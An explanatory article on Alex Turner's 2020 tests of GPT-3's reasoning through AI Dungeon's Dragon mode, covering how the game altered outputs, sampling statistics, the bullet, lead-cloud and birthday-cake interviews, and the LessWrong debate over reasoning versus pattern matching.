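# Alex Turner's 2020 test of GPT-3's reasoning through AI Dungeon, and how the judgments held up

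## GPT-3 in July 2020 and what AI Dungeon gave access to

GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in May 2020, is a language model, a program that predicts how a text continues. That July, Alex Turner, a researcher in AI alignment (how to make AI systems do what people intend), asked it a series of odd hypothetical questions, such as where a bullet would go if gravity switched off three seconds after the shot, or what would happen in New York if the clouds overhead turned to lead. He posted the transcripts on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, as *To what extent is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?* (2020). Some readers saw reasoning in the answers, others saw pattern matching on partly memorized web text, and a few doubted that anyone in the thread had defined the difference clearly enough.

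Turner used GPT-3 through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game made by Latitude, because he had no direct access to the model. The game altered the output in ways that he and his readers learned about only later. How much readers can learn about GPT-3 from the transcripts depends partly on those alterations.

Turner was then at Oregon State University, and his published work was about a different kind of AI from GPT-3. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (June 2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli trained agents in a grid-based game to finish a task without damaging their surroundings. The method penalised an agent for changing its ability to pursue another, randomly generated goal. In his 2022 thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner estimated a chance of about 70 per cent that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years unless the field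 changed course. Someone who expected that would care whether a text predictor had begun to reason.

Turner used a game because OpenAI was limiting access to the model. On 11 June 2020 OpenAI announced an API, a service that let other people's software send GPT-3 a text and get back a continuation, but it was open only as a private beta, by application. The company argued that few outsiders could afford to run such a large model themselves, and that hosting it let the company cut off anyone who misused it. Some applicants never got access. OpenAI refused Marcus and Davis, so a colleague ran the 157 tests for their paper *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* in August 2020.

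Meanwhile, anyone could subscribe to AI Dungeon. Its paid Dragon setting ran on a version of GPT-3, and the first week was free. Turner told his readers to start the trial, choose Dragon in the settings, open a new game in "custom" mode and type in any scenario. Players could therefore use a game about wizards and necromancers to set up an interview with Stephen Hawking.

### How GPT-3 produces a reply

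GPT-3 works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it scores every token in a fixed vocabulary by how likely that token is to come next. It computes these scores using 175 billion parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) puts the training text at 570 gigabytes. GPT-2, the previous model, had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text.

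Take the prompt "Would you prefer chicken or", which *2019: A.I. Dungeon*, a history of the game, uses as its illustration. Suppose the model considers only four continuations and scores them as follows: "beef" 2.5, "fish" 1.35, "pork" 1.0 and "gravel" −1.0. (The scores come from a worked example by Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, who attach them to the options of a customer-service program. The menu is invented.) A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

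p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(i) is the score of one candidate, the sum runs over all the candidates, and T is a setting called the temperature. The same four scores give different probabilities as T changes:

| Next word | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| beef | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| fish | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| pork | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| gravel | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

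Sampling means drawing the next token at random with these probabilities. At a low temperature the draw is nearly always "beef", and at a high one even "gravel" has a chance. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so software takes the most likely candidate every time instead. Marcus and Davis had their tests run at zero, and most of them also at 0.7 with top-p, which drops the least likely candidates before the draw. At temperature 1, a top-p of 0.9 would drop "gravel" and keep the other three candidates.

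The program then adds the chosen token to the text, and the model scores the vocabulary again for the next one. Earlier tokens cannot be changed, so the rest of an answer has to continue from any unlucky draw early on.

AI Dungeon also has a button that throws away a reply and draws another for the same prompt, which players call a reroll. Rerolling does nothing to the probabilities, but it changes what a reader gets to see. At temperature 1 "pork" comes up in one draw out of seven, yet a player who draws ten times will see it at least once with a probability of 78 per cent. So a single good answer says little about how often the model would give it, and a good answer picked out of ten says less. (Whether Turner picked his answers fairly became a quarrel of its own in the comments.)

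The model's only record of a conversation is the text in its input. Two people who submit the same text with the same settings should therefore get replies from the same distribution, whether they typed it line by line or pasted it in all at once.

### What AI Dungeon changed

Nick Walton wrote the first AI Dungeon for a hackathon in spring 2019, as a student at Brigham Young University, using a small version of GPT-2. Later that year he moved the game to the full 1.5-billion-parameter version, which he trained further on stories from an interactive fiction website. He also let players type whatever they liked instead of choosing from a menu. Dragon followed in the summer of 2020. In his announcement on the AI Dungeon blog, Walton described several weeks of work with OpenAI, including fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of texts) on the game's own data.

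People soon began using Dragon to find out what GPT-3 could do. On 2 August 2020 Nick Walton, posting on Twitter as nickwalton00, told them it was "a poor test of GPT-3's abilities in general". His first reason, which surprised many of them, was that GPT-2 generated the passage AI Dungeon added to a player's custom prompt at the start of a game. Latitude had arranged this to stop people from using the game as a back door to OpenAI's API. Walton said everything after that passage ran on GPT-3. One subscriber replied that he had bought the premium version specifically to get GPT-3, and asked where Walton had disclosed any of this before.

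Walton named several other differences when asked. Latitude had fine-tuned the model on text adventures and chosen sampling settings to suit the game. It disabled certain tokens to improve the writing or make it safer, and cut replies off at certain points, for instance to remove a trailing sentence. It sent the model only about the last 1,000 tokens of the story, roughly 750 English words. GPT-3 itself could take in 2,048 tokens, according to the paper that introduced it, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020).

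The short context window is mostly a nuisance for a test of reasoning, because in a long interview the opening instructions drop out of it unless the player pins them. The fine-tuning probably matters more. Training on adventure stories pushes a model towards drama and jokes, and one LessWrong commenter suspected that some of Dragon's apparently stupid answers were attempts at a game master's humour. The same training probably didn't teach it any physics. A silly answer from Dragon is therefore weaker evidence against GPT-3 than a good answer is in its favour, although the unknown sampling settings make both harder to interpret. Players could adjust the randomness to some extent. One blogger, in a post of 23 July called *GPT-3* (2020), reported better answers after switching to Dragon and turning the randomness down at the same time, so it is unclear which change helped.

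Turner added a correction to his post on 19 August 2020. He wrote that he had used Dragon in custom mode, and that the first reply in that mode came from GPT-2 at the time.

The problem seems limited, because according to Walton, GPT-2 wrote only the passage directly after the opening prompt. It could therefore have written at most one reply per game, along with any rerolls of it, and only where Turner had put a question in the opening prompt instead of just describing the scene. The replies to the bullet questions are not in doubt, because Turner mentioned that he had first asked "Hawking" many unrelated physics questions, which put GPT-2's passage well before the exchange he printed. In the lead-cloud interview, GPT-2 could have written the first reply, which accuses him of lying, but not the later ones about crushed buildings.

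It is harder to tell which model wrote the text where Turner printed several completions of one prompt, such as a set of stories in which gravity reverses every minute. GPT-2 may have written the whole set if he pasted that prompt into a fresh game and kept rerolling, but it is unclear from his correction whether he did. Several of the stories handle the premise well, which is mild evidence that GPT-3 wrote them.

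GPT-2's passage also affected GPT-3's output indirectly. It stayed in the text that GPT-3 continued, at least until it fell outside the 1,000-token window, and a model that imitates the text before it will imitate a clumsy opening too. Turner had noticed how much the context mattered and advised readers to make sure they got a "smart" instance of GPT-3.

### The same dialogue, typed and pasted

Rafael Harth, another LessWrong user, had by then encountered GPT-2 without knowing it. In *The "AI Dungeons" Dragon Model is heavily path dependent* (Harth, 2020), he wanted to find out how often GPT-3 answers ethical questions sensibly. He set up an interview with Amalia Torres, an invented philanthropist and utilitarian known for brief, precise answers. The interviewer first asks her two easy questions, whether to murder someone for no reason and whether to save a drowning child. The interviewer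 then asks whether to press button A, which kills ten random people, or button B, which saves ten random children from malaria.

Harth collected two sets of ten replies to the button question. For the first set, Harth typed the interview in stages and let Dragon write Amalia's answers to the easy questions. For the second, Harth pasted the finished transcript, unchanged, into a new game as a single prompt. If the model's only input is text, the two sets should have been similar.

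In the staged interview, seven of the ten replies named button B and three were non-answers. But with the pasted text, Harth counted only five replies as sensible, and one of them arrived at the right button ("Button A...I mean button B"). Two of the others recommended pressing both buttons.

For that first dialogue, Harth had rerolled the early answers until they were good. A second dialogue used early answers more or less as they came, and they were worse. Amalia opposed saving the drowning child. This time the staged interview produced five replies for button B, three for button A and two non-answers. Harth listed the replies from the pasted version but did not tally them. One chooses button B by name, another chooses "the one with the kids", a third only restates what the buttons do, and the other seven dodge the question or reject both buttons. All ten begin with a sigh or "Oh", whereas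 the staged replies open in more varied ways.

Harth called this path dependence and concluded that it made the original question impossible to answer with Dragon. On this view, other people's transcripts mostly couldn't be checked either, since only the first reply in a game was easy to reproduce.

Walton's disclosure provides a simpler explanation. In the staged interview, GPT-2 wrote Amalia's first answer and GPT-3 wrote the rest, including the reply about the buttons. In the pasted version, that reply was the first continuation of a custom prompt, so GPT-2 wrote it. Harth had unintentionally given the same text to both models. The one reply Harth thought other people could reproduce did not come from GPT-3.

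The comparison of the two models is small, and the headline numbers for the first dialogue somewhat overstate GPT-3's advantage. Besides the GPT-2 reply that stumbled onto button B, three of the pasted GPT-2 replies said to press "the one that saves more lives", which is the right choice without the letter. If those count, the score is seven for GPT-3 against four for GPT-2, and with ten replies from each model, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide more than a third of the time. The second dialogue also favors GPT-3, by five to two on the same generous count, but is no more conclusive. Both dialogues do show a qualitative difference, in that Amalia often loses track of the question under GPT-2 but usually takes a position on it under GPT-3, sometimes the wrong one.

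Before Walton's disclosure, the commenter Andy Jones had offered other explanations. He was fairly confident that Latitude wrapped the player's input in extra text before sending it on, so that pasted and typed prompts reached GPT-3 in different forms. He also wondered whether the redo button added something to discourage the model from repeating earlier replies. Another commenter, Viliam, said only that he had thought these models predicted each word from the words before it, and that he was now confused. After Walton posted his thread, someone returned to the discussion and gave Harth and Viliam partial credit for not making up an explanation, but gave Jones none.

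That seems a little hard on Jones. He was wrong about the mechanism but right that the oddity came from the game, and he had warned people not to infer GPT-3's behaviour from AI Dungeon's. Harth recalled that someone had guessed that custom mode used GPT-2. Harth had dismissed the idea at the time because it seemed to imply that GPT-2 wrote all the custom replies, and some were too good for GPT-2.

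Nobody can now repeat the comparison on the original set-up. By 2023, the name Dragon referred to a different model, a 17-billion-parameter system from AI21 (Latitude, *Playing AI Dungeon*, 2023).

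## What Turner asked and what GPT-3 answered

Turner published five interviews. In four, GPT-3 plays the physicist Stephen Hawking, and in the other it plays itself, introduced in the prompt as an extremely intelligent chatbot. Towards the end of the fifth interview, the speaker's name changes from Hawking to Cecilia, and Turner doesn't explain why. Most of the questions describe situations that few people have probably written about, which makes it harder for a model to answer by reproducing its training text. Turner added comments in square brackets, often just "wow" or "eh", and said he hadn't regenerated any answer unless he noted it.

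That covers the individual answers but not Turner's choice of conversations. The first interview is a set of excerpts, and he ran it to replicate what he called "earlier maybe-reasoning", though it is unclear which exchange he meant. Elsewhere in the post he quotes another conversation that opens with the same bullet question, word for word, and goes worse, so he asked GPT-3 that question at least twice.

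### The bullet

Turner started with two easy cases. He told "Hawking" to ignore air resistance and asked where a bullet goes if someone shoots it straight up, first in a world without gravity and then with normal gravity. GPT-3 answered both correctly. He then asked what would happen if gravity acted for only the first three seconds after the shot.

Gravity slows a rising bullet by g, about 9.8 metres per second every second. If a bullet leaves the gun at speed v and gravity stops T seconds later, its upward speed at that moment is v − gT. If this is positive, the bullet is still climbing and nothing will slow it any more, so it never comes back. If it is negative, the bullet has already landed or is falling, and a falling bullet will keep moving down at the same speed without gravity. The bullet therefore escapes only if v is greater than gT.

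For three seconds of gravity the required speed is 29 m/s, which any gun can reach. For five minutes it is 2,940 m/s. Turner quoted muzzle speeds from Wikipedia of 120 to 370 m/s for black powder muskets, a little over 1,200 m/s for the fastest rifle cartridges and up to 1,700 m/s for tank guns, so after five minutes of gravity all of these projectiles come down. (Treating g as constant makes little difference here, since a bullet fired at 1,176 m/s climbs about 71 kilometres, where gravity is only about 2 per cent weaker.) The question is a good test because changing one number reverses the right answer.

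GPT-3's answers, in the order Turner got them, were these:

| How long gravity lasts | Speed needed to escape | GPT-3's answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Any | Never comes back | Yes |
| Forever | Beyond any gun | Falls | Yes |
| 3 seconds | 29 m/s | Never comes back | Yes |
| 5 minutes | 2,940 m/s | Never comes back | No |
| 5 minutes, asked again | 2,940 m/s | Falls | Yes |
| 2 minutes 1 second | 1,186 m/s | Falls | Yes, except for the very fastest guns |
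| 3 minutes | 1,764 m/s | Never comes back | No |

In the three-second case, GPT-3 explained that the bullet leaves the influence of Earth's gravity after three seconds, which Turner marked "wow?". Before asking about five minutes again, he told GPT-3 that its answer was incorrect and restated the problem. GPT-3 changed its answer but explained it with the same "gravity... duh" it had given for normal gravity. When Turner asked why the bullet falls in one case and not the other, GPT-3 replied that gravity had influenced the bullet for more than three seconds. He then asked how long gravity would have to last for the bullet to fall back, and GPT-3 answered "about two minutes".

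This was the answer that impressed Turner. Two minutes of gravity takes 1,176 m/s off a bullet's upward speed, which is close to the muzzle speed of the fastest rifles, and he called the answer roughly correct. In the comments he wrote that GPT-3 had reasoned correctly about muzzle velocity versus temporary gravity, which he didn't think pure pattern matching could explain.

The transcript doesn't support quite that much. Apart from the two-minute limit GPT-3 named, every answer in the table is a choice between two outcomes, and one of the correct ones came right after Turner had ruled out the alternative. Without that answer and the two easy cases, there are four answers about temporary gravity, two right and two wrong, which is no better than guessing. GPT-3's answers for three seconds, for three minutes and for five minutes the first time also fit a much simpler rule, that a bullet never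 comes back if gravity ever switches off. GPT-3 departed from that rule only twice, once just after Turner had rejected it and once just after GPT-3 had named two minutes as the limit.

GPT-3 can't have reached its answer of two minutes by choosing at random between two options, but the answer is less precise than it looks, because Turner never said what kind of gun he was firing. Dividing the muzzle speeds on Wikipedia's list by g gives a limit of 12 to 38 seconds for the muskets, about two minutes for the fastest rifles and just under three minutes for the tank guns, so a wide range of answers would have matched some gun on the list. By then the conversation also contained one duration after which the bullet escapes (three seconds) and one after which it falls (five minutes), so a round number between them was a natural continuation even for a model with no idea how fast bullets are. GPT-3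 may have had a rough sense of the speeds, but then it is odd that it said the bullet would escape after three minutes.

When Turner later tried the dialogue again, he found "Dr. Hawking" quite a bit dumber and wondered why, since he hadn't rerolled the original.

Turner also posted an economics question in the comments, with a similar result. He asked what would happen to the gold market if anyone could turn any material into gold. After one reroll, GPT-3 answered that the price wouldn't change, because there was a limit to how much a person could transmute. That assumption was defensible, and Turner had not ruled it out. He called the answer incorrect and removed the limit, and GPT-3 then answered that the price would plummet. A few questions later, it answered that the value of gold would skyrocket.

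### Fires, lead clouds and other altered worlds

The first interview also includes three questions about lighting a fire. When asked about a fire underwater, GPT-3 first said it didn't know, then guessed that the fire would go out for lack of oxygen. It said a fire in space would go out for the same reason. It said a fire in a forest would burn everything up, but Turner noted that he had regenerated this answer twice because GPT-3 had at first said there was no oxygen in the forest either. The earlier answers were still in the text GPT-3 was continuing, and it seems to have copied them. Without Turner's note, readers could take all three answers as evidence that GPT-3 knew how fires burn.

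Turner then asked for a story about living on Earth while gravity switched between attraction and repulsion every sixty seconds. The "Hawking" reply was a short prediction that the planet would be flung into space. Seven stories follow. They are the most useful sample in the post because Turner said he had printed every story he generated, though GPT-2 may still have written them. In the one he marked "wow", two friends grab a tree, lose their grip and rise into the sky, then fall back and die, and a squirrel eats them. In another, a car floats upwards, drops and breaks into pieces.

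Turner thought the vast majority of the stories showed a solid understanding of the request. A stricter reader would probably say two or three of the seven did. Only the tree story and the car story have somebody or something rise and come back down. In two others, gravity disappears and returns. In two more, the change in gravity crushes a man to death, though repulsion should throw him off the planet. The remaining story shares its first 35 words with the tree story, including the typo "a apple". Two random outputs are unlikely to match for that long, so Turner probably kept the opening and regenerated the ending, which would make the sample slightly smaller than seven.

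The second interview was about clouds turning to lead. GPT-3 first rejected the premise, then said it didn't know everything, and answered only after Turner coaxed it. It said the clouds would turn to lead "due to the change in pressure" and that the buildings would more than likely remain standing. Two replies later, it said the people inside were suffocating and the buildings were collapsing on them. When Turner asked why, GPT-3 said that lead is very dense, so the clouds would be very heavy. That was the right idea, but it then added that the buildings would collapse under their own weight. It never mentioned that the clouds would fall, although people could hardly be crushed under the lead unless they did. It guessed that people in the rest of the country would be very sad, because most of them knew someone in New York.

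The third interview has the worst answer and the one Turner admired most. He described a deaf Chihuahua playing in the street while a car approaches from behind, honking and not slowing down. The intended answer was that the car hits the dog. In GPT-3's answer, the dog danced for the car on its hind legs until the enraged driver got out and beat it to death. The story uses the deafness, since the dog can't hear the driver's threats, but the dog starts dancing "at the sight of the car", which Turner had said it couldn't see. Dragon's training on adventure stories may have contributed to this answer.

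Turner next asked for a story about someone who catches fire on turning more than five degrees to the left. He rerolled several times because the first few stories rambled. In the version he kept, a boy defies his mother and turns 20 degrees, and the classroom catches fire instead of the boy. After that he turns only in steps of at most a quarter of a degree, a clever way around the rule if the limit applies to each turn separately. Later he takes a girlfriend to dinner and needs a long time to park "for fear of burning it down". Turner commented that GPT-3 had inferred that being unable to turn left would make driving difficult, and called this amazing.

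The sentence about parking connects the fire rule with driving. But when Turner asked why parking took longer, GPT-3 gave an explanation that makes little sense. It wrote that the man was waiting ten minutes "for the spots to move from his turns", and that an algorithm locked the car until it reached the right angle. By the end of the exchange, GPT-3 had written that turning the wheel to the right was also dangerous.

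### The unread book and the birthday cakes

In the fourth interview, Turner tested whether GPT-3 could keep track of what a character doesn't know. Bob is pretending to read a history of the French Revolution. He knows no French, so he has no idea what the book is about, and his friend Steve asks him for a summary. GPT-3 first gave Hawking's own summary, that the Revolution was bloody and brutal. When Turner asked what Bob would say, GPT-3 answered that Bob says he didn't understand the book.

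Turner printed about ten other completions and estimated that only about 30 per cent of the responses were decent. The rest were non-sequiturs or very wrong, such as the one in which Bob says the book is in English, which he doesn't speak. The 30 per cent estimate is the only success rate in the post. At that rate, five responses would include at least one decent one 83 per cent of the time.

Even some of the decent replies conflict with part of the set-up. Bob is pretending, so one would expect him to bluff, yet in most of the replies he admits he can't read the book or says nothing. In the one reply where he bluffs about the contents, he tells Steve that the book is full of inaccuracies and that people told many lies during the revolution, though he isn't supposed to know there is a revolution in it.

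Turner then asked GPT-3 how many birthday cakes he had received if he was 25 and got two every birthday, but somebody stole one on his fifth. The answer is 49, because two cakes on each of 25 birthdays make 50, less the stolen one. GPT-3 answered 586, then changed it to 585 in the next sentence. Turner rerolled many times and never got the right answer.

This is a harder test than the bullet in one respect, because a guess has almost no chance of being right. It is also the clearest failure in the five interviews. Turner didn't say how many rerolls "many" was. Even a model that succeeds about one time in seven could fail twenty times in a row, so we can't conclude that Dragon could never solve the problem. But it couldn't do so at all reliably, even though the problem needs only a multiplication and a subtraction.

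### Pink giraffes and frictionless cats

The fifth interview is mostly about ecology. GPT-3 said that if giraffes were bright pink, they would have a hard time hiding from predators, and trees would become overgrown because giraffes would be eating less. The inference about trees is good because nobody had asked about them, although GPT-3's sentence is garbled and seems to say that giraffes eat other animals. Another completion was just "What?". Turner explained that pink giraffes would stick out in the savanna, and GPT-3 then agreed that this would be a problem, but this is little evidence of reasoning because Turner had already given the explanation.

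The answers to other questions are hard to mark. Turner asked what would happen if dolphins could see in every direction and through solid objects at any distance. In one completion, the dolphins catch more prey and their population explodes. In another, there is probably no effect on the ecosystem ("not sure I agree with that one", Turner wrote). In a third, the dolphins suffer from sensory overload, to which he added "Yes, true". These answers disagree, and a sympathetic reader could defend at least two of them. Readers can use a question like this to spot nonsense, but not to tell whether GPT-3 worked out its answer or just produced a plausible one.

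Some of GPT-3's answers about frictionless cats can be checked against physics. In one completion, the cats fell over as soon as they tried to walk and slipped out of the arms of anyone who picked them up, which is about right. In another, they picked up speed rapidly by running, but a cat with no grip on the floor can't push itself forward. In a third, GPT-3 claimed that skating cats would damage the Earth's ecosystem. When Turner asked why, it changed the subject to human organs rattling around inside a frictionless body.

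Turner had more trouble with a question about dogs that can breed only once every four years, and only on top of Mount Hood. GPT-3 first said it didn't know, then in another completion suggested that dogs might go extinct. Turner then asked for a story about such a breeder and published the third and sixth rerolls. In the third, a breeder named Bill and his retriever only set off for his truck. In the sixth, they reach the summit.

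### "Smart" instances

Turner's main conclusion was that GPT-3's capabilities depended heavily on context. He warmed up "Hawking" with physics questions, and also found that starting from writing by smart people tended to improve answers to other questions. He therefore advised getting a "smart" instance. The underlying model was the same each time, so this meant a conversation that was already going well.

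Other users had come to a similar view. Kaj_Sotala (2020) collected people's results with the model in a LessWrong post, *Collection of GPT-3 results*, and Turner linked his interviews there. In the same thread, FactorialCode suggested that GPT-3's main limitation was that its output mirrored its training text, so by default it would be no more coherent than an average person. FactorialCode also suggested that text by smart people could switch it into a mode where it wrote smart text.

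Turner contributed an example to Kaj_Sotala's thread. He had given GPT-3 two real articles as context from the Sequences, a series of essays on rationality well known on LessWrong, and on the first try it wrote a new one about philosophy and mathematics. The style was convincing enough that one reader who came back to the browser tab and skimmed the last paragraphs didn't notice that a program had written them. The essay states Gödel's incompleteness theorem more or less correctly, but it wrongly credits Gödel with proving that nobody can describe the world with perfect precision.

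The advice about smart instances is sensible for anyone who wants good answers, but it is a problem in a test because the tester can blame any bad conversation on a dumb instance and start again. Fixing the warm-up in advance and counting every conversation that followed would have helped.

Turner's last example is the other conversation that began with the question about a bullet without gravity. This time GPT-3 answered that the bullet flies upward, then hits something and explodes. It also wrote the interviewer's next line, in which the interviewer objected that bullets don't explode when they hit things. Turner noted that he hadn't typed this and described it as GPT-3 making fun of a straw version of itself.

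A language model continuing an interview can write either speaker's lines, so it isn't strange that GPT-3 switched speakers. The exchange shows that a wrong answer from "Hawking" didn't always mean GPT-3 lacked the relevant fact. It is harder to tell whether GPT-3 had noticed a mistake, since an interviewer who has just heard something silly is quite likely to object.

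## Whether the answers showed reasoning: the debate in the comments

Turner's readers could all see that GPT-3 got some strange questions right and answered others with nonsense, but they disagreed about how much the right answers proved.

Turner believed GPT-3 was reasoning at least some of the time. Besides the bullet, he pointed to the lead clouds and the stories about reversing gravity. He found it remarkable that GPT-3 could answer such questions at all, even if it sometimes failed.

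Another commenter reached a similar view by repeating a test from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models. In January 2020, Marcus had published a list of easy problems that GPT-2 got wrong. In one, which Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* reprints, someone puts two trophies on a table and adds another, and GPT-2 gives the total as five. Marcus argued that GPT-2 had no more common sense than ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned its users' statements into questions.

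The commenter put similar problems to a "Hawking" character in AI Dungeon. GPT-3 answered that an anvil dropped on a foot crushes it and that drinking hydrochloric acid by the bottle kills you. It correctly answered that A is bigger than C if A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C, and it got two out of three sums about cookies right. The commenter concluded that Marcus was wrong and that GPT-3 could reason to some degree, though not as well as an adult human. But Marcus had been writing about GPT-2, so good answers from a larger model are evidence only against the idea that size wouldn't help. When a sceptic asked why a program that could reason wasn't yet a general intelligence, someone replied that corvids can reason too but haven't built a civilisation.

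Turner's sharpest critic thought he judged GPT-3's answers far too generously. Turner had been amazed when GPT-3 wrote that a man who catches fire when he turns left needs extra time to park. The critic suspected that GPT-3 had merely associated cars with turning and fire with car fires, and compared this to a chatbot that has learned to answer "How are you?" with "I'm doing fine". The critic argued that reasoning, unlike pattern matching, is consistent, precise and transparent enough to let people send a satellite into space on the first try. The critic also argued that because a bullet can only fall or not fall, guessing would produce a few right answers among wrong ones.

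That is a fair description of most of the bullet transcript. Turner replied that GPT-3 could have been much more wrong about the burning man, for example by ignoring the strange rule. That also seems right. He added that wrong answers barely showed up in most of the interviews, which overstates GPT-3's accuracy.

Another sceptic accepted that GPT-3 contained an enormous number of facts, including muzzle speeds, and could recognise which ones a question called for, but didn't think this amounted to reasoning. Someone objected that picking out the relevant facts and getting from them to an answer were both hard for older AI programs, which worked from explicit rules. If "recognition" covers both, it includes much of what people usually call reasoning.

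Some commenters thought it was a mistake to ask for a yes-or-no answer on whether GPT-3 was reasoning. skybrian preferred to ask what kinds of computation could produce such answers. Good test-takers can score fairly well on subjects they don't fully understand, through bluffing and a bit of luck, and GPT-3 might be doing something similar. Finding out would take more than one casual session, because GPT-3's answers are randomly sampled and a tester needs many answers to the same question.

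A commenter called oceaninthemiddleofanisland separated three senses of "capable":

- In the literal sense, a model is capable of reasoning if it demonstrates it once.
- In the probabilistic sense, it has to give correct lines of reasoning more weight than incorrect ones, consistently and across many subjects.
- In the practical sense, it has to be reliable. Nobody would call a car capable of driving itself if it chose its steering at random and sometimes ended up in the ocean.

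The commenter thought GPT-3 passed in the literal and probabilistic senses but not in the practical one, at least with the sampling methods of the time. The probabilistic sense is probably the most useful because it can be measured. OpenAI's API could display the probability GPT-3 assigned to each token, so a tester could compare the probabilities of a right answer and a wrong one. But the commenter cited no such comparison, and AI Dungeon's players couldn't make one.

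oceaninthemiddleofanisland also doubted that very good pattern matching and reasoning were distinct enough to argue about. In people, pattern matching is quick and effortless, while reasoning is slow and is mostly for unfamiliar problems. That contrast may come from the way human brains turn practised skills into habits, and it might not carry over to a language model.

### Could GPT-3 have copied its answers?

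skybrian pointed out that GPT-3 had partially memorised a collection of web pages that probably included a lot of basic physics questions with answers. Some of "Hawking's" replies might therefore be paraphrases. One defender replied that GPT-3 would lack the ability to reason only if it had copied all of its answers, and that this was hard to believe of questions people had just made up.

Turner granted that stories about clouds turning to lead could already exist, but asked whether they did. oceaninthemiddleofanisland searched and found only something vaguely related on Worldbuilding Stack Exchange, a site where people ask about invented worlds. Another commenter thought stories about gravity reversing were more likely to exist.

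A search can't settle this, though. skybrian suggested elsewhere that GPT-3 might be remixing several clichés at once, without repeating any wording that a search engine would match. Someone in Turner's thread proposed a better test but hadn't run it. The idea was to generate story ideas at random from so many parts that there are more possible ideas than words on the internet, then ask GPT-3 to write those stories. Ten parts with a hundred options each would be plenty, since they allow 10^20 combinations.

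oceaninthemiddleofanisland had a more general argument, that GPT-3 can't remember everything in 570 gigabytes of text and has to learn patterns that compress it. On storage alone this is weaker than it sounds. At two bytes each, 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes, and ordinary compression software shrinks English text to roughly a third of its size. The better part of the argument is about repetition. Training changes the parameters only slightly with each passage, so a single page about lead clouds would leave very little trace, whereas a poem that appears 600 times might leave a lot.

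Gwern Branwen, a writer who had access to the API and published a long collection of GPT-3 experiments, found this with Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". GPT-3 kept reproducing chunks of the original, even after he edited in lines where the monster won.

Arithmetic raised the same problem. A commenter suggested that GPT-3 might have stored a table of sums for numbers of up to three digits, which would need about a million entries. A table for five-digit numbers would need ten billion, so some people took success with longer numbers as a sign of real calculation. The commenter wasn't convinced, and complained that hardly anyone was studying the wrong answers. The errors weren't random, and could have indicated what GPT-3 was doing.

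### How many good answers are enough?

GPT-3's defenders liked to quote Branwen's rule, "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence". A bad answer may come from a clumsy prompt or an unlucky sample, so he asked whether any prompt could get a good one. He compared this to giving a child an IQ test, which is hard to ace by accident but easy to fail on purpose.

The sceptics' worry is easy to put into numbers. If each draw is good with probability p, the chance of at least one good answer in n draws is

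1 − (1 − p)^n

For Bob and his French book, Turner put the chance that a given answer is good at about 0.3. The chance of at least one good answer in five draws is then 1 − 0.7^5, or 83 per cent, even though most of the answers are bad.

This limits Branwen's rule but doesn't refute it, because one success means less when a guesser would often succeed too. Someone guessing by coin toss would get the bullet question right at least once in five attempts 97 per cent of the time, so one success there proves nothing. One of GPT-3's defenders made the same reservation about small sums. Six plus eight has infinitely many wrong answers, so getting it right once in three or ten tries seems to require some knowledge, but less if GPT-3 tends to answer with small numbers anyway.

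The sceptics also counted the failures as evidence against reasoning. One said they wouldn't expect a system with a real reasoning process to swing between excellent answers and gibberish. Several people blamed the sampling. One compared GPT-3 to a chain of identical siblings who each predict one word of a text and pass the text on, unable to tell the next sibling what they had in mind.

In *GPT-3, belief, and consistency*, skybrian suggested that GPT-3 might be more like a large, lossy memory than like someone with beliefs. A library can hold two books that disagree, because it only stores them. On that view, it is unsurprising that GPT-3 contradicts itself and that many of its clever answers are borrowed from what it has stored.

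The discussion of sampling ended in doubt about what it means for GPT-3 to "know" something. Suppose GPT-3 explains gravity by general relativity with probability 0.1 and by Newton's theory with probability 0.9. It has picked the better theory out of a vast number of possible sentences, and doubling the odds of relativity three times would make that answer nearly as likely as Newton's. But suppose the probabilities are 0.1 for relativity, 0.2 for Newton and 0.7 for a complete non sequitur. The commenter who raised this case thought our fuzzy concept of knowing something breaks down there, and nobody in the thread offered a clearer concept.

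### Cookies and playing dumb

Several commenters suspected that GPT-3 was giving worse answers than it could. One explained why with *What If?*, Randall Munroe's book of answers to absurd physics questions. If someone tore out a page and asked you to predict the missing answer, you could pick likely words from the other pages, but you would do much better by working the answer out. Training on prediction therefore rewards reasoning. It rewards it only where the original writer reasoned well, however, and on much of the web the likeliest continuation is a poor answer. (The argument gives a reason to expect reasoning from a good enough predictor, but it can't tell us whether GPT-3 was good enough.)

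The cookie sums seemed to support this. "Hawking" said that two plates with one cookie each hold two cookies, and then that three plates with one each hold eight. GPT-3 then wrote the interviewer's next line too, in which the interviewer politely disagreed and gave the correct total, three. The commenter running the test took this as proof that GPT-3 knew more than its answers showed. "Hawking" then correctly said that three plates with two cookies each hold six.

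A different player couldn't get GPT-3 to say how many cookies there are on four plates with two each. Someone else laid the problem out like a textbook, under the heading "Exercise 11", and GPT-3 completed it with "There are four plates, so there are eight cookies." The player then reported needing about 20 tries to get a right answer, and even that one read "There are 4 cookies, so the answer is 8." It began with the word "Answer", like the textbook version, so the player had probably been using the same format. The repeated failures weaken the case that GPT-3 only needed the right prompt.

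Most of the failed attempts gave 4, the number of plates. Repeating the number of plates would also produce the right answer whenever there is one cookie on each plate, including in the interviewer's correction, though it can't explain the six. Someone who guesses a number from one to ten at random has an 88 per cent chance of guessing eight at least once in 20 tries. If these were first replies in a custom game, the player was testing GPT-2 rather than GPT-3.

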